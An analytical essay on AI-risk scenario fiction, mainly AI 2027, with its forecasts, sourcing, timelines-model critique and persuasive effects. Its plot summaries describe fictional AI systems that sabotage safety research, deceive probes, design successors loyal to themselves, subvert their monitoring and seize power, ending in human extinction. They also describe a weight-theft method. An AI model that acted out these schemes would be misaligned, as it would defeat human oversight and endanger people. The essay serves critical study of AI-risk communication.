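The scenario centers on OpenBrain, an invented American company three to nine months ahead of its competitors. Its managers decide to build AI systems that are good at AI research, because each system will help them build the next one sooner. A "progress multiplier" measures this effect. A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain's researchers improve their algorithms as much in one week with AI as they would in a week and a half without it.

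| Date in the story | Newest system | Multiplier | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | Tests suggest that the system could survive and copy itself if it escaped |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 | Coding is fully automatic |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | 10 | Most human researchers can no longer contribute |
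| August 2027 | Agent-3 | 25 | The White House plans for an arms race |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 | Researchers find signs of misalignment |

*AI 2027* attributes about half of AI progress to better algorithms, and the multiplier applies only to that half. The other half comes from extra computing power, which OpenBrain adds no faster than before. A multiplier of 10 therefore makes overall progress about (10 + 1) ÷ 2, or 5.5, times as fast as normal. In the scenario's March 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. Research becomes only four times faster, because coding is not the only bottleneck.

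Competition with China keeps OpenBrain from slowing down. In mid-2026 the Chinese government begins to merge the country's AI research around a company called DeepCent, and in February 2027 its spies steal Agent-2. AI 2027 describes the theft in detail: about 25 servers each leak 4% of the model file, in pieces small enough to avoid a spike in network traffic, and the operation takes less than two hours. China has too few chips to make full use of the model. By the autumn, though, DeepCent is only two months behind, and anyone at OpenBrain who argues for caution has to justify losing that lead.

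Misalignment develops gradually. OpenBrain's staff train each system on difficult tasks and reward it for success, with a small amount of training in honesty. Outside subjects such as mathematics and coding, they cannot tell an honest answer from one that only looks honest, so they reward both. Agent-3 is caught lying less often as training goes on, which could mean it has become more honest or better at lying. Agent-4 ends up with a drive to succeed at tasks and advance AI research, and treats the company's rules much as an ambitious chief executive treats regulation. It plans to build a successor that will serve Agent-4's goals instead of OpenBrain's.

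This part of the plot depends heavily on a guess that AI systems will stop reasoning in English. From March 2027, OpenBrain's systems instead pass strings of numbers to themselves, which humans can't read. "AI 2027" calls this "neuralese" and predicts that companies will adopt something like it because it carries over 1,000 times more information than text. But it also says that AI systems may still be reasoning in mostly honest English when they automate research. Researchers would then notice misalignment much more easily, and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic".

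In September 2027, researchers find that Agent-4 does better at some safety research when they add random noise to its workings, as if it had been using some of its ability to sabotage the work. Probes that look for particular thoughts inside the network also keep detecting thoughts of deception and takeover. Each result has an innocent explanation, and the probes are known for false alarms. The safety team wants to go back to Agent-3, but the managers are unwilling to give up their lead on circumstantial evidence.

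A whistleblower then gives the team's memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, foreign leaders demand a pause, and the White House puts government officials on a joint committee that oversees the company. The committee has to decide whether OpenBrain may continue to use Agent-4. Readers choose between two endings, and the committee votes 6–4 in both.

### The race ending and the slowdown ending

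In the race ending, the committee lets OpenBrain carry on after some quick fixes, which remove the warning signs but not the problem. Agent-4 designs Agent-5, a superintelligence whose only goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. Over the next two years Agent-5 gains authority by being extremely useful. It advises politicians, manages an economic boom and persuades the American armed forces that they need its weapons, while China's equally misaligned system does the same in Beijing. In 2029 the two systems propose a peace treaty under which a single new system will replace them both. People celebrate, but the new system inherits its makers' goals and has no rival. In mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons because humans are in the way of its factories.

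The AI Futures Project's scenario places the last realistic chance to prevent humans from losing control of AI in December 2027, during a cheerful holiday season with a booming economy and friendlier politics. Control is lost years before anyone is hurt, and the people who warned about it become a joke because nothing bad has happened. The project also avoids giving Agent-5, the AI in the scenario, the power to hypnotise people through a screen, since readers would find that hard to believe. Agent-5 wins by ordinary lobbying and office politics, and the project argues that the plot would still work if it were no better at these than a typical corporate lobbyist.

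In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain cuts the link through which copies of Agent-4 share their thoughts. The company brings in outside researchers, who question isolated copies about their earlier work. The copies can no longer coordinate their answers and contradict one another, which is enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down. OpenBrain then trains Safer-1, which reasons in English so that humans can follow it. Safer-1 has a multiplier of 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4, and is still misaligned, but it can't plot without the researchers noticing. By reading its reasoning, the researchers learn which kinds of training produce the goals they want, and in January 2028 they have a system that is both readable and aligned.

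The danger shifts from misalignment to a small group's control of AI. To protect OpenBrain's lead, the president uses emergency powers to transfer most of its American competitors' computing power to it, raising its share of the world total from 20% to 50%. Between ten and twenty executives and officials now decide what the most powerful system on Earth will do, and some of them daydream about ruling the world. The AI Futures Project explains that they hesitate partly because secret loyalties are hard to hide in readable systems. The AI Futures Project's *Our first project* calls the outcome "utopia (sort of)", but *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes it as an irreversible concentration of power.

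Kokotajlo says that he and his colleagues did not write *AI 2027* to teach a particular lesson. They wrote the race ending first because it seemed most plausible to them, then looked for the most likely way for humans to stay in control from the same starting point. They think the committee is right to slow down, but they do not recommend its other actions. Comparing the endings nevertheless suggests two conclusions. The evidence about Agent-4 is the same in both endings, so a committee that waits for proof may never get any. A committee that acts and solves the technical problem still has to stop its own members from abusing the result.

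The slowdown ending is less secure than its neat plot suggests. It works because Agent-4 has not prepared a consistent lie in case its copies are separated, and because hundreds of researchers, with AI systems doing most of the intellectual work, take about three months to solve a problem that nobody has yet solved in reality. The authors could have written either step differently, just as the makers of *Threshold* could have let the artificial heart fail.

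### A story with no dates to defend

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use fiction to illustrate an argument they make elsewhere in the book. They hold that AI companies cannot reliably give a superintelligence the goals they want, that almost any other goal would lead it to seize power and resources, and that humanity would then die out. Yudkowsky puts the chance of this at 99.5% if anyone builds one with present methods, and Soares puts it above 95%.

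The second part of Yudkowsky and Soares's book tells the story of an AI system called Sable. As Konstantinou summarises it in *Move Fast and Kill All Humans*, Sable blends into human society, quietly acquires money and power, sabotages competing AI companies and, with human help, creates a virus that causes cancer. As a result, people depend on Sable even more, and the story ends with the extermination of humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares say that only the ending is a prediction, which applies if somebody lets a story like this one begin. They claim to know where almost all paths lead, but not which path events will take.

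*AI 2027* faces the same difficulty, and compares writing about a system cleverer than any human to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. It still describes what the system does step by step, arguing that much of the exercise's value would be lost if it simply announced that the system finds a way to win. Critics can therefore dispute a particular month, chip count or vote. By contrast, showing that Sable's virus could not work would not damage Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, because they could replace the virus with something else.

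This makes the Sable story safer to publish but much harder to learn from. Nobody will be able to check its accuracy in 2027 or 2030. Its one prediction could be proven wrong only if somebody built a superintelligence and people survived, and by then a warning would be useless.

The case therefore depends on the argument outside the story, and Konstantinou, who teaches English at the University of Maryland, finds a gap in it. He grants that power is useful for many goals but denies that a system with such goals would want as much power as possible, since wanting to cross the street does not compel him to conquer the city. The story can't settle this point, because it shows only how Sable behaves, and a reader can doubt that a real system would behave the same way. He calls the story "simultaneously baroque and thin", but thinks that its flaws matter little and that it would be a mistake to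 dismiss the authors.

### Scenarios that start from a good ending

Writers of hopeful scenarios usually choose the ending first and then work out how the world could get there. The Future of Life Institute required this in its 2022 worldbuilding contest. The 144 teams had to describe the year 2045 in a world where AI systems as capable as humans had existed for at least five years. They also had to assume that the United States, the European Union and China had kept an uneasy balance of power, that there had been no major war or other global catastrophe, and that the future looked bright.

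The format resembles that of *AI 2027*. Each team wrote a timeline from 2022 to 2045 with at least two events and one figure, such as a rise in GDP, for every year. The organisers disqualified entries that covered fewer than ten years. But teams also submitted two accounts of a day in someone's life, a kind of writing Kokotajlo distinguishes from his own. The institute stated that "worldbuilding is not prediction" and allowed unlikely worlds as long as they were believable and consistent. Its ground rules also settled in advance whether a race between great powers ends in catastrophe and whether humans keep control, the questions that take up most of *AI 2027*.

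A Cambridge team won second prize in a worldbuilding contest with a world called Meraki, described in CSER's *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022). In Meraki, a network of AI systems known as Cores coordinates most of human society from an enormous underground computer in Antarctica. The Cores are too alien for people to talk to, so friendly "Avatars" work as teachers, doctors and diplomats on their behalf. A United Nations agency founded by an AI system checks that the central system takes account of values from around the world. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the AI system Agent-5 also helps design its own monitoring, and it sabotages it. The Cambridge team's summary attributes Meraki's safe outcome mainly to a vast increase in funding for alignment research from the late 2020s. This is a reasonable hope, but it does not explain what the researchers discovered.

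The AI Futures Project published its own hopeful proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026. Its announcement, *AI 2040*, describes the proposal as "a recommendation, not a prediction", and Alexander calls it a wish list in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). It still takes the form of a scenario, in which presidential candidates first try out increasingly dramatic ideas about AI on the campaign trail, and the American and Chinese governments then take action that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

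In the central event, the United States and China agree to prevent AI systems from rapidly improving themselves, with checks on both sides. Several companies in several countries then develop AI slowly and in the open. Kokotajlo told Axios that the companies should reveal "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a trained system, so that outsiders can check their safety work. Even with this slow development, the economy roughly doubles every year, and by the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans do paid work.

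The same group had already written about how such a deal could fail. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, American and Chinese diplomats discuss a treaty in December 2027. Their engineers think they could verify it, but neither government wants to appear to give in, and neither trusts the other not to cheat, so they reach no agreement. Anyone who found that scene convincing will want to know what has changed in Plan A. In a comment beneath the announcement, one reader suspected that Plan A just assumes political leaders will come to see AI as the safety community does. The reader also thought an American government frightened enough to sign the treaty would probably take over the AI companies, and complained that Plan A leaves out this possibility.

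Another reader, in the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubted that politicians would finish reading such a strange document. In Axios' *First look*, Kokotajlo responds to this kind of doubt by saying that it is still good to recommend the right thing to an audience that probably won't listen. That is a fair defence of a set of recommendations but would be a poor defence of a forecast, and readers who know the group for *AI 2027* could easily mistake the plan for a forecast.

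### How AI 2027 has fared

In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) scores each numerical prediction for speed, where 1 means the world moved as fast as the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. The project found that progress overall had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, the step from fully automatic coding to superintelligence, which takes up most of 2027 in the scenario, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

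The 65% figure depends on how the authors averaged their 15 numerical predictions, seven of which were about computing power. If every prediction counts equally, the mean is 75% and the median 84%. Averaging by category gives a lower figure, between 58% and 66%. The authors reasonably preferred this method because the supply of chips is easier to foresee than what AI systems will do with them.

The accuracy of individual predictions varied a lot. The authors had expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in software, to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. In a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, the graders later wrote that revenue had moved still further ahead of the scenario.

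Two of the low scores reflect the AI Futures Project's earlier mistakes more than the progress of AI. METR's measure of task length grew at 1.04 times the speed of a typical run of the project's original model, but at only 0.66 times the speed of the curve on the project's website, which the project had drawn incorrectly. The other low score was for how much AI speeds up research. After the scenario appeared, METR published a randomised trial in which experienced programmers took longer to finish their tasks when they could use AI tools, and the project concluded that it had set the starting point too high. It explained to a reader that its estimate for late 2025 was therefore about the same as its original one for the start of that year, even though it believed that AI tools had improved in between.

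The authors judged that most of their descriptions in words had come true, but this is weaker evidence because some were too vague to be proved wrong, and the authors admit that their account of how companies train AI systems was already correct when they wrote it. A more serious miss for the plot is OpenBrain's lead of three to nine months over other American companies. The authors put the real gap at the end of 2025 at two months or less, and if three companies are level, a 6–4 vote by one company's committee can't stop the race.

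The *AI 2027* team has also changed its expected dates. At publication, its members considered 2027 the most likely year for human-level AI, but their medians, the dates by which they thought it had a 50% chance of arriving, were somewhat later. Lifland's median for an AI system that could replace the best programmers was 2030. In July 2025 the team corrected its model, which moved the model's median back by a year and a half. By early 2026 Kokotajlo expected full automation of coding in 2029 and superintelligence about a year after that, while Lifland expected automation in the early 2030s and superintelligence two years later.

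During 2026 their estimates moved earlier again. In Plan A, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without government action, which fits Kokotajlo's earlier dates but is well before Lifland's. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Kokotajlo in August, report that he thinks current trends put superintelligence only a few years away. One would expect people watching a fast and noisy trend to revise their estimates this much in both directions. The revisions also suggest that readers should not have given much weight to the exact year in the title.

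Politics has diverged from the story more than technology has. In *AI 2027*, staff first ask for a halt in September 2027, in closed meetings at one company, and the public learns of it only through a leaked memo. In July 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that employees of four competing companies were asking Washington to help build a plan for slowing AI down. *AI 2027* correctly predicted that some of the people who build these systems would want to slow down and would be unable to arrange it alone. But the real request came 14 months earlier than in the scenario, from far more people, and in public. It is also a poor test of the forecast, because AI researchers had been widely discussing *AI 2027* for over a year, and some signatories may have got the idea from it.

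## What sources and references do in a work of fiction

*AI 2027*, a story about an invented company, comes with more than 70 notes and five research supplements. References in a work of fiction can support only claims about what already exists. They can support a present fact, such as how much computing power a company used to train a real model, or an experimental finding, such as that a certain kind of reward teaches a system to deceive. They can also support a trend up to its latest measurement. They can't show that an event in the story will happen, because nobody has observed it.

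### One passage of AI 2027, sentence by sentence

The AI Futures Project opens its account of late 2025 with OpenBrain's new data centres. The table groups the claims in that passage, and one from slightly later, by type. "Operations" are the individual calculations a computer performs while training a model.

| Claim | Kind | What the authors attach to it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain is building the largest data centres in history | Invention | A note with more invented detail, including 2.5 million chips and $100 billion spent |
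| Training GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25 operations | Present fact | A note that defines the unit |
| Training OpenBrain's latest public model, Agent-0, took 10^27 | Invention | Nothing |
| The new data centres will be able to train a model with 10^28 | Trend, extended | A note that gives the training time and refers to a supplement |
| Other companies are spending heavily to keep up | Trend, extended | Nothing |
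| Training Agent-1 to write code and browse the web also makes it a good hacker | Mechanism, applied to an invented system | Nothing |

The figure for GPT-4 is the only number in the passage that describes something real, and it has no source. OpenAI didn't disclose it when it released the model, so it must be an outside estimate. The claim about hacking is plausible because programmers and hackers use many of the same skills. "AI 2027" could have cited tests of existing models to support that claim, but those tests would not have been evidence about Agent-1.

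Readers can check the sentence about the new data centres for themselves. The notes give 2.5 million chips and 150 days of training. A later note assumes that each chip performs 10^15 operations a second and is in use 40% of the time. Together these give

2.5 × 10^6 chips × 10^15 operations per second × 0.4 × 150 days × 86,400 seconds per day ≈ 1.3 × 10^28 operations

The invented data centres are therefore large enough to train the invented model. The same sentence, however, wrongly describes 10^28 as a thousand times GPT-4's figure, when it is 500 times. The plot doesn't depend on this, and readers can find the mistake only because the authors printed both numbers. The calculation shows that the parts of the story are consistent with each other, but not that any company would spend the $100 billion.

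### What the notes add

Some of the other notes work like ordinary references. In the story, China's best company is about six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026. Kokotajlo and Lifland compare this with January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that could compete with one OpenAI had released the month before. They think the real gap was wider than a month because OpenAI had probably had a similar model for some time before the release. The release dates are facts and the wider gap is a reasonable inference, but the six-month gap in 2026 is a guess.

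Many notes make the story more precise without giving evidence for it. Where the story describes unreliable AI assistants in mid-2025, a note adds the forecast that they will score 65% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks on which a typical skilled human scores 70%. The forecast makes the description easier to prove wrong, though no more likely to be true. Another note gives the calculation behind the "billions of dollars" that OpenBrain pays people to record themselves working: 20,000 full-time workers at $100 an hour for 2,000 hours a year would cost $4 billion.

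Kokotajlo and Lifland also use notes to admit that they are guessing, which readers who skip the notes will miss. They specify the type of contract the Pentagon gives OpenBrain, then write that they are "not at all confident" it is the most likely one and chose it to be concrete. They also admit that their paragraphs on how an AI system acquires drives include speculation, since nobody can look inside a large neural network and read off its goals.

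In one note, Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that people who rated AI answers during training gave higher marks to claims with citations. The systems learned to supply citations, and to make one up if no relevant source existed. According to some research they mention, the systems at least sometimes know that a citation is fake. Raters who reward citations without opening them therefore teach a system that a citation only has to look real.

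### Footnotes, works cited, endnotes and links

People who judge fiction can make the same mistake as those raters. *Beyond Control*, a short e-book by Michael Backlund and Alexandra Sfez, received an honourable mention in the Future of Life Institute's Superintelligence Imagined contest. It is aimed at readers aged 16 to 25 and follows four scientists who accidentally create an AI system that advances rapidly towards superintelligence. Backlund and Sfez describe it as fiction "rooted in real data" and give it footnotes. Two of the judges praised this in their published comments. Beatrice Erkers loved that it had "footnotes for credibility", and Justin Liang called it factually rooted and mentioned the references on its website. Neither said whether the footnotes support the sentences they accompany, although scientific accuracy was one of the contest's criteria.

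Effct makes a stronger claim for the works cited beside its magazine covers, describing them as "ensuring scientific accuracy". A list of works can't ensure this, because a designer may misread a source or invent a headline that doesn't follow from it. Unless the designer also links each work to a particular detail on the cover, viewers can't tell which details have a source and which are guesses.

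Some makers use a well-known expert in a similar way. Another prize-winner, the YouTuber Dr Waku, interviewed the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and the judge Elise Racine wrote that featuring him added credibility. The AI Futures Project prints a recommendation from Bengio near the top of *AI 2027*. He recommends the scenario as a way to notice important questions and adds that nobody has a crystal ball, so he is not endorsing the dates, though readers who see only his name could easily think he is.

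P. W. Singer and August Cole made references a central part of their method. Their 2015 novel *Ghost Fleet* depicts a war between the United States and China, and *Burn-In*, from 2020, follows an FBI agent who works with a robot. Both have extensive endnotes that give real sources for the technology in the plot. Singer and Cole call this "useful fiction", meaning research-based stories meant to help officials and officers prepare for what might happen. An officer who doubts that a weapon in the novel could exist can look up its source. But the endnotes can't show that China would start the war, or that the weapon would work as well in battle as it does in the novel. Because the notes are at the back, they don't interrupt the story, but readers can also finish it without checking any of them.

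The essayist Gwern Branwen links many phrases in his 2022 story *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* to machine-learning research. The story is about an AI system that escapes during a training run. A link is more exact than a list of works because it shows which words the source is meant to support. But a sentence can describe both a real technique and an invented disaster, and a reader may think the link supports both.

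In *AI 2027 misrepresents scientific reports*, Davies makes this kind of complaint about *AI 2027*, saying that it repeatedly cites reports that contain no evidence for its predictions. A commenter agreed that linking to papers that don't really support a point is poor practice, but found the faults in the project's forecasting model much more worrying. Davies's complaint is fair wherever a report doesn't support even the trend or mechanism behind a prediction, but it would be unfair to expect a report to contain evidence of the future event itself.

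### The contest brief's 10% figure

The Future of Life Institute made a mistake of this kind in its own contest brief. It told entrants that AI researchers saw a 10% chance of "a system of this kind", meaning a superintelligence, by 2027, but added in brackets that the prediction was for "High-Level Machine Intelligence".

The figure matches a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. They defined high-level machine intelligence as the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is stricter than the institute's definition of superintelligence because it includes physical work, but looser because a machine could meet it without outperforming the best human experts. The respondents were therefore not estimating when superintelligence would arrive.

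The wording of the question also changed the forecasts. When Grace and colleagues asked separately when all human occupations would be fully automatable, the date for a 10% chance moved from 2027 to 2037, and the date for a 50% chance moved from 2047 to 2116. The answers should have been similar, since a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Entrants who read only the brief saw 2027, the earliest of these four dates, and could not have known about the other three.

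References also age, and survey figures about AI age quickly. The 50% date for high-level machine intelligence was 2047 in the 2023 survey, but 2060 in a similar survey by the same group a year earlier. By October 2026, most of the period covered by the 10% estimate had passed. The same researchers might now give a higher probability because AI systems have improved so much, or a lower one because so little time is left. An artwork from 2024 that quotes the old figure will still present it as what researchers think.

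Some of the material the Future of Life Institute recommended was already old at the time of the contest. Its three introductions to superintelligence all appeared before ChatGPT: a 2015 article from the blog Wait But Why, a 2017 video by MinutePhysics and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. An entrant could still learn the general argument about misalignment from them, but very little about how companies build the systems people now use.

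The notes to *AI 2027* include an example of how quickly such details go out of date. Kokotajlo and Lifland write that the coding agent Devin "currently costs $500/month" and that the price of any given level of AI capability falls about fiftyfold a year. If that rate applied to Devin, the same ability would cost $10 per month after a year.

### How the story used its supplements

The supplements to *AI 2027* cover computing power, AI systems' goals, security, timelines and takeoff (how quickly progress accelerates once AI systems do the research). Many readers assumed the team had built its models first and then written a story around the results. A commenter on *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* reported that most people they had talked to outside AI research were extremely surprised to learn otherwise.

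Kokotajlo answered by reconstructing the history of each supplement with Lifland, as best they could remember. The team wrote the story and the supplements side by side over several months. It copied its computing figures directly into the scenario. Early work on AI systems' goals led it to give the fictional systems goals useful for almost any purpose, such as gaining resources. The security research mostly confirmed that China could plausibly steal a model, and influenced some details of the theft. The takeoff model helped the team choose milestones and decide how much each one speeds up research, but Kokotajlo and Lifland weren't sure whether it had changed the pace of the story.

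The timelines supplement had the least influence on the plot, although it concerns the date in the title. Kokotajlo chose 2027 because it was his own median when the team began writing, as Lifland also told AXRP. He had based that median on general arguments and a crude early version of the model. Later modelling and new evidence moved his median to 2028 before publication. The team considered setting the story a year later, but decided that this would take a lot of work and hardly change the story's implications, so it mentioned the later medians in a note instead. Kokotajlo says that the team would have rewritten the scenario if the model had made 2027 look implausible.

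The timelines supplement to *AI 2027* was mainly a check on a date the team had already chosen. Oliver Habryka, who helped produce the project, compared the supplement to the rough calculation a blogger might do to make sure an idea isn't completely crazy. He wondered whether the project would have been better without any supplements. Kokotajlo thought the comparison undersold the supplements, but found it more accurate than the idea that they had no meaningful influence on the story.

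The team said in the same discussion that the timelines model took about 5% as much effort as the scenario. They sent the model's write-up to everyone who received the later drafts of the story, but think almost none of them looked at it. The large number of people who reviewed *AI 2027* is therefore good evidence that the story had careful readers, but not that anyone had examined the timelines model.

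### What a physicist found in the timelines model

In June 2025 a pseudonymous computational physicist, titotal (2025), examined the model's written explanation and its roughly 300 lines of code in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. The model uses two methods to estimate when an AI company will first have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply.

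The simpler method extends METR's trend in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, using the length at which they succeed 80% of the time. It starts from 15 minutes in 2025 and continues until the length reaches a threshold. Lifland set this at ten years. Nikola Jurkovic, who worked on the model with him, set it at six weeks. Both gave a probability of roughly 40% to a curve on which every doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the time needed for n doublings is

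t(n) = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9^n) ÷ 0.1 months

As n increases, 0.9^n shrinks towards zero, so the total never exceeds 45 months. The first ten doublings take about 29 months, the next ten take about ten months, and the ten after that take less than four. On this curve, AI systems would be able to complete tasks of infinite length after 45 months.

This happens whatever the starting point is. When a Reddit user changed the initial task length from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the model's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, though the median moved to 2035. titotal accepts that a formula can be a good approximation for a few years even if it later breaks down, but finds almost no reason to prefer this one. The model also treated the 10% reduction as certain, even though it is one of the numbers that most affect the result.

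One of the arguments for the curve counted against it. Lifland and Jurkovic had noted that AI companies now release their models sooner after training them. If older models were finished longer before their release, the gaps between finished models were longer than the release dates suggest, and progress was slower than it looks. Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

titotal also ran the model backwards, to see what it implied about the past. According to the code, AI progress in 2025 was about 66% faster than in 2022 because of help from AI systems. Jurkovic's own estimate in the supplement was that AI tools had made research on algorithms between 3% and 30% faster. The supposedly ordinary exponential curve had a similar problem. Lifland and Jurkovic added the same speed-up to it, so it also grew faster than an exponential.

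They preferred the second method, which begins with RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks on which METR compares AI systems with human experts. The supplement shows a curve fitted to past scores to predict when AI systems will match the best human, but the code uses dates that the two forecasters chose themselves instead of this curve. The fitted curve gave an 80% range from early 2026 to early 2027. Jurkovic's range ran from August 2025 to November 2026, and Lifland's from September 2025 to January 2031. titotal first called the presentation a falsehood, then withdrew the word after finding the forecasters' dates in a table, but still thought the presentation misled readers.

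This is a more serious problem for a work of fiction than a badly chosen formula would be. The forecasters had used their own judgement, but readers who doubted the story's date could turn to the supplement and find real scores, a graph and a fitted curve, and would naturally assume that the date depended on them. The forecasters were entitled to use their judgement, and Lifland says the fitted curve informed their estimates, but the supplement made the forecast look more closely tied to the evidence than it was.

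METR's trend had only 11 data points at the time, and many curves fit so few points. titotal drew six such curves, each with a plausible argument behind it. On some, a superhuman coder arrives within about a year, on METR's own trend it arrives between 2031 and 2035, and on the last it never arrives.

Almost a million people visited the *AI 2027* website in its first few weeks, but hardly any of them can have looked at the code. Even those who did could miss faults. *The practical value of flawed models* reports that its writer had run the simulation earlier and set the probability of the strange curve to about zero because it looked suspicious, but had missed how strange it was, along with several of the other faults.

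### How the forecasters replied

Lifland had checked a draft of the critique for factual errors, and he replied on the day it appeared, speaking for Kokotajlo as well. He acknowledged several mistakes, including that a graph the team had shared did not represent the model's typical output, and the team paid titotal $500. He disagreed that the model was bad. He thought a superhuman coder by 2027 remained a serious possibility and that the model, despite its flaws, was the best anyone had published.

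He and Kokotajlo reported the effect of the corrections in a longer reply, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. They fixed the faults found by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, along with a few the team found itself. Under the simpler method with Lifland's settings, this moved the median date from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. The one outright bug that titotal found accounted for nine months of the change and had also caused much of the trouble when the model ran backwards.

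The two sides still disagree about the curve. Lifland now thinks he should have given faster-than-exponential growth a probability higher than his original 45%. He argues that an AI system that outperforms humans at tasks of every length has, by definition, no limit on the length of task it can complete, so growth must become faster than exponential at some point if AI systems are to reach that level in a finite time. He also argues that someone who can manage a thousand-year project needs few new skills to manage a two-thousand-year one.

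The supplement had mentioned the first of these arguments but doubted that it applied, because METR counts how often a system succeeds, not how often it beats a human. titotal had dismissed it, arguing that a task of infinite length would take a human forever. Even if Lifland is right about the far end of the curve, his argument gives no reason to think the acceleration had begun by 2025, or that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, rather than 2%.

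They also disagree about what a flawed model is good for. titotal objected to people making decisions about their lives on the basis of "shoddy toy models". In their longer reply, Lifland and Kokotajlo argue that people have to make such decisions anyway, so a rough estimate is better than none. Someone who goes to law school and ignores AI, for example, is implicitly betting that it won't transform the profession soon. Gregory Lewis, a commenter on the critique, took titotal's point instead to be that the supporting work was too weak to persuade anyone who didn't already find the scenario credible.

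These positions are compatible, because the model may have been the best available and still have added very little to the case for the story. After correction, the model gave a probability of about 30%, high enough to take *AI 2027* seriously as a possibility. But a modelling choice or a bug could move the date by months or years, so the supplement was never good evidence for a month-by-month story.

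### Whether citations and labels affect belief

titotal suspected that *AI 2027* spread so widely because it combined a compelling story with research that looked rigorous. This is a guess about readers, and nobody can test it from visitor numbers. Psychologists have tested related questions with other kinds of text.

For their 2017 paper *The Citation Effect*, Adam Putnam and R. J. Phelps asked people to judge whether trivia claims were true, some of which included a citation in the text. They reported that citations moderately increased belief. Participants in such an experiment have little else to judge by, while the reader of a scenario can also consider the plot, the writer's reputation and the date, so a footnote in a story could have a smaller effect. The effect could also be larger if footnotes make readers see the whole work as research.

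Melanie Green and Timothy Brock, who developed the standard questionnaire for narrative transportation, tested whether labelling a story as fact or fiction changes its effect on readers. In four experiments published in 2000, with between 69 and 274 participants each, people read stories with one label or the other. One story was about a psychiatric patient who kills a child in a shopping mall. Readers who were more absorbed in a story held beliefs that agreed with it more closely. The label generally affected neither how absorbed they were nor what they believed afterwards.

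Neither pair of researchers used a scenario about AI. A murder in a shopping mall is much easier to believe than a machine that takes over the world, so readers might pay more attention to the label on a story about superintelligence.

Still, Green and Brock's result is a reason to doubt one of the judges' assumptions in the Superintelligence Imagined contest. *Zara Mars*, a graphic novel that won $10,000, is about a spaceship captain who discusses the risks of superintelligence with her ship's sentient AI. In comments that the Future of Life Institute published, Alexis Harrell found its predictions relatively accurate and accepted some sensationalism because she thought readers would expect it in a comic book. Readers may well expect exaggeration and still believe part of it. They can't tell from a general label such as "comic" or "fiction" which details the writer made up. Kokotajlo and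 Lifland did give this information about the Pentagon's contract, but in note 41.

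## How stories change beliefs and policy attitudes

People who use fiction to warn about superintelligence hope that a story will absorb its audience, make the risk feel closer to their own lives, shift their attitudes, and finally lead them to support a law or treaty that would reduce the risk. The process can fail at any step. A viewer may enjoy a film and still think that nothing like it will happen. Another may come to fear AI but distrust governments too much to want them in charge of it.

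Psychologists and political scientists have studied each of these steps, but with stories about a stabbing, failing satellites and a household robot. None of the experiments described below used *AI 2027*, *Writing Doom* or any other work about superintelligence, so applying their results to such works takes some guesswork.

### What absorption does to a reader

Melanie Green and Timothy Brock, who tested the fact and fiction labels, also supplied the theory behind the first step. *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (Green and Brock, 2000) defines narrative transportation as an "integrative melding of attention, imagery, and feelings" and suggests three ways it could change beliefs. Absorbed readers are reluctant to stop and argue with the story. They also have something like a real experience, and people form strong attitudes from experience. Finally,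 they grow attached to the characters, so the characters' views and misfortunes influence them more.

People weigh an argument by comparing it with other things they know. According to the theory, people absorbed in a story temporarily lose access to some of that knowledge. A viewer who knows a good objection to the case for expecting misalignment may therefore not think of it until the film is over.

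In the first experiment, 97 students read "Murder at the Mall", the nine-page story about a psychiatric patient who kills a child. They answered questions about beliefs that the story implies but never states, and 15 more about how absorbed they had been. The more absorbed half rated stabbings as more common, by about 1.1 points on an index of two eight-choice questions. They also showed more support for restricting psychiatric patients' freedom, scoring 96 out of 120 compared with 87 for the less absorbed half, although this difference just missed statistical significance.

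People who already fear violence might find the story more gripping, which could also explain the correlation. To check this, Green and Brock asked 50 students about their beliefs five to nine weeks before the students read the story. Those earlier beliefs did not predict who became absorbed. In a later experiment with 258 participants, Green and Brock used reading instructions to make some people less absorbed, and those people agreed less with the story. This is better evidence that absorption changes beliefs, because the experimenters controlled how absorbed people were.

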